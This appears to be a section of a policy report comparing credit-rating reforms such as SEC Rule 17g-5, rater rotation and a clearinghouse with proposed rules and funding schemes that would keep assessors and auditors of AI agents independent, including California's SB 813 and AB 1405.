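Huang and Wang's suggestion that companies share private information with every agency resembles a rule the SEC had already tried for structured finance. Under Rule 17g-5, which took effect in June 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a deal must post the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use the data to publish unsolicited ratings. The SEC hoped that the threat of a stricter second rating would discourage the hired agency from inflating its own.

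Agencies have made little use of the data. Analyzing a deal is expensive, nobody pays for an unrequested rating, and the agency risks annoying a bank that might hire it next time. An agency that looked at ten or more deals in a year also had to rate at least a tenth of them, so it could not look at the data merely to learn from it.

Dodd-Frank also reduced the agencies' access to information by removing their exemption from Regulation FD, an SEC rule that restricts companies from giving important private information to selected outsiders. *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies then shared less bad news with the agencies, and that downgrades became less timely.

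The failure of Rule 17g-5 suggests that giving rival assessors access to data about AI agents, without paying them, would achieve little. If a vendor had to give rivals the same production logs it gave its own auditor, few would read them for free. A large customer or an online marketplace could pay a second assessor to read them. Checking only a few of the first assessor's results would cost much less than a full audit.

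### Assigning and rotating raters

The most radical reform, proposed by Senator Al Franken, never took effect. It would have had a board, rather than the issuer, choose the first agency to rate each structured product. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea and then set up a system of assigned raters, unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in 2012 but has adopted neither Franken's system nor an alternative.

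In the version Bush favors, an independent clearinghouse would choose an agency at random, collect the issuer's fee and pass the issuer's information to the agency, so the issuer and agency would never negotiate. The clearinghouse would judge agencies by how often the debt they rated defaulted and whether debt with the same grade paid similar yields, and could penalize those that did badly. Critics objected that this would reduce competition and innovation, and that the clearinghouse might favor the three largest agencies.

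The critics have a point about competition, because if five agencies each receive a fifth of the work whatever they do, none gains by being more accurate. The clearinghouse therefore has to reward accuracy, which requires a reliable way to measure it. A clearinghouse for bonds could use decades of default records, but one for AI agents would have to either define failure and collect records of it, or rely on repeat tests like those in Gujarat, where random assignment worked. Repeat tests are more practical for now, because the clearinghouse can run them within days of the original test.

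The European Union still lets issuers pay for their ratings, but since 2013 it has generally required issuers of re-securitizations, which are securities built from tranches of other deals, to change agencies after four years. An issuer that pays for a rating of any structured product must also get a second rating from another agency. Bush considers the European approach more effective than the American one and would extend the rotation requirement to all structured products.

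Little evidence supports extending the EU's rule that issuers of re-securitizations must rotate rating agencies. The EU has banned most new re-securitizations since 2019, so the rule has had almost nothing to apply to. Under rotation, an issuer can still pick a lenient successor, and the agency knows that other issuers are watching how it treats this one. In Gujarat, where plants had to change auditors after three years, the auditors still filed false reports. A second rating doesn't help either if one agency loosens its standards to match the other, as happened with CDOs.

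None of these reforms did much to open the market to competitors. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issued 95.1% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to SEC figures that Bush cites.

### California's rules for AI assessors

California's SB 813 allows the issuer-pays model. According to the text published by CalMatters, an independent verification organization may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The state must also consider whether an applicant can manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. Each designated organization must report each year any changes in its funding sources.

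The ban on fees that depend on results prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but the prospect of repeat business can have the same effect. Suppose an assessor charges $200,000 a year whatever it finds. If it is lenient, the client stays for five years and pays $1 million. If it is strict, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves after the first year, so the assessor earns $600,000 on average. The assessor therefore earns an average of $400,000 more by being lenient, even though no single payment depends on a result.

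A companion law, AB 1405, sets rules for the auditors themselves. From January 2029, nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. Under the conditions listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine systems they designed or operated for the client. Anyone who had an important role in the audited work at the client within the past year may not take part in the audit. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register, and auditors may not punish employees who report it.

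Legislators weakened one of these conditions before they passed the bill. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and ask the client for a job soon afterward. Dodd-Frank's look-back rule at least requires a credit rating agency to re-examine a rating when someone who worked on it takes a job with the client.

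The registration rule probably does not apply to most current trust scores for AI agents. It covers audits of controls for legal compliance, and a firm that attacks an agent with test prompts and publishes a letter grade is not doing that kind of audit. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it expected California's regime to add to a patchwork of different standards.

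Brundage and colleagues agree that fees should not depend on results but argue that this is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They want public registers of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, which would have to follow these rules but could also gain business from them.

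Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and at least 11 to stay below 10%. They doubt that these limits would work for auditors of the most advanced AI developers, because there are so few such developers. The limits would suit certifiers of AI agents much better, since thousands of companies sell or use agents. A new certifier could be allowed to exceed the limit in its first year but required to meet it by its third.

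| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813's rule on fees | Payment for a good result | A strict assessor may lose the next contract |
| AB 1405's register | Anonymous or unregistered auditors of legal compliance | A registered auditor may still use weak tests |
| AB 1405's rule on jobs | Job talks during an audit | Job talks the day after it |
| AB 1405's audit report | Hiding an audit's limits from the client | The report goes to the client, which may not have to publish it |
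| Brundage and colleagues' limit on dependence | Reliance on one large client | All clients may prefer a lenient auditor |
| Brundage and colleagues' standard contracts | Special terms for a favorable audit | The client still chooses the auditor |

### Paying assessors from a common fund

Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment that does not come directly from the assessed company. They list insurers, regulators' funds, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources, but do not yet recommend any because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

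*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels it cites. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. The plan resembles Franken's clearinghouse, with a levy in place of a fee for each rating.

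The companies would still have some influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying. A law making the levy compulsory would remove this threat. Whoever appointed the fund's managers would then have the power to choose the raters, so the law would also have to keep the companies from controlling those appointments.

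A fund for auditing AI agents could collect a share of sales, perhaps through the marketplaces where customers buy them. A levy on capital spending would not work, because many of the companies that sell agents own no data centers. Suppose 1,000 vendors each sell $5 million of agents a year and pay 0.5% of it into the fund. The fund would collect $25 million a year, enough for 125 thorough audits at $200,000 each, or one per vendor every eight years. Auditing every vendor annually would require a 4% levy.

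The fund could manage with a smaller levy by running cheap automatic tests on every agent and fully auditing a random sample. Agents that handle money or private records could have a higher chance of selection. Vendors would not know when they would be audited or by whom, so they could not shop for an assessor or prepare an agent for a particular test. The fund would have to publish bad results as well as good ones, or buyers would again see only the grades vendors wanted them to see.
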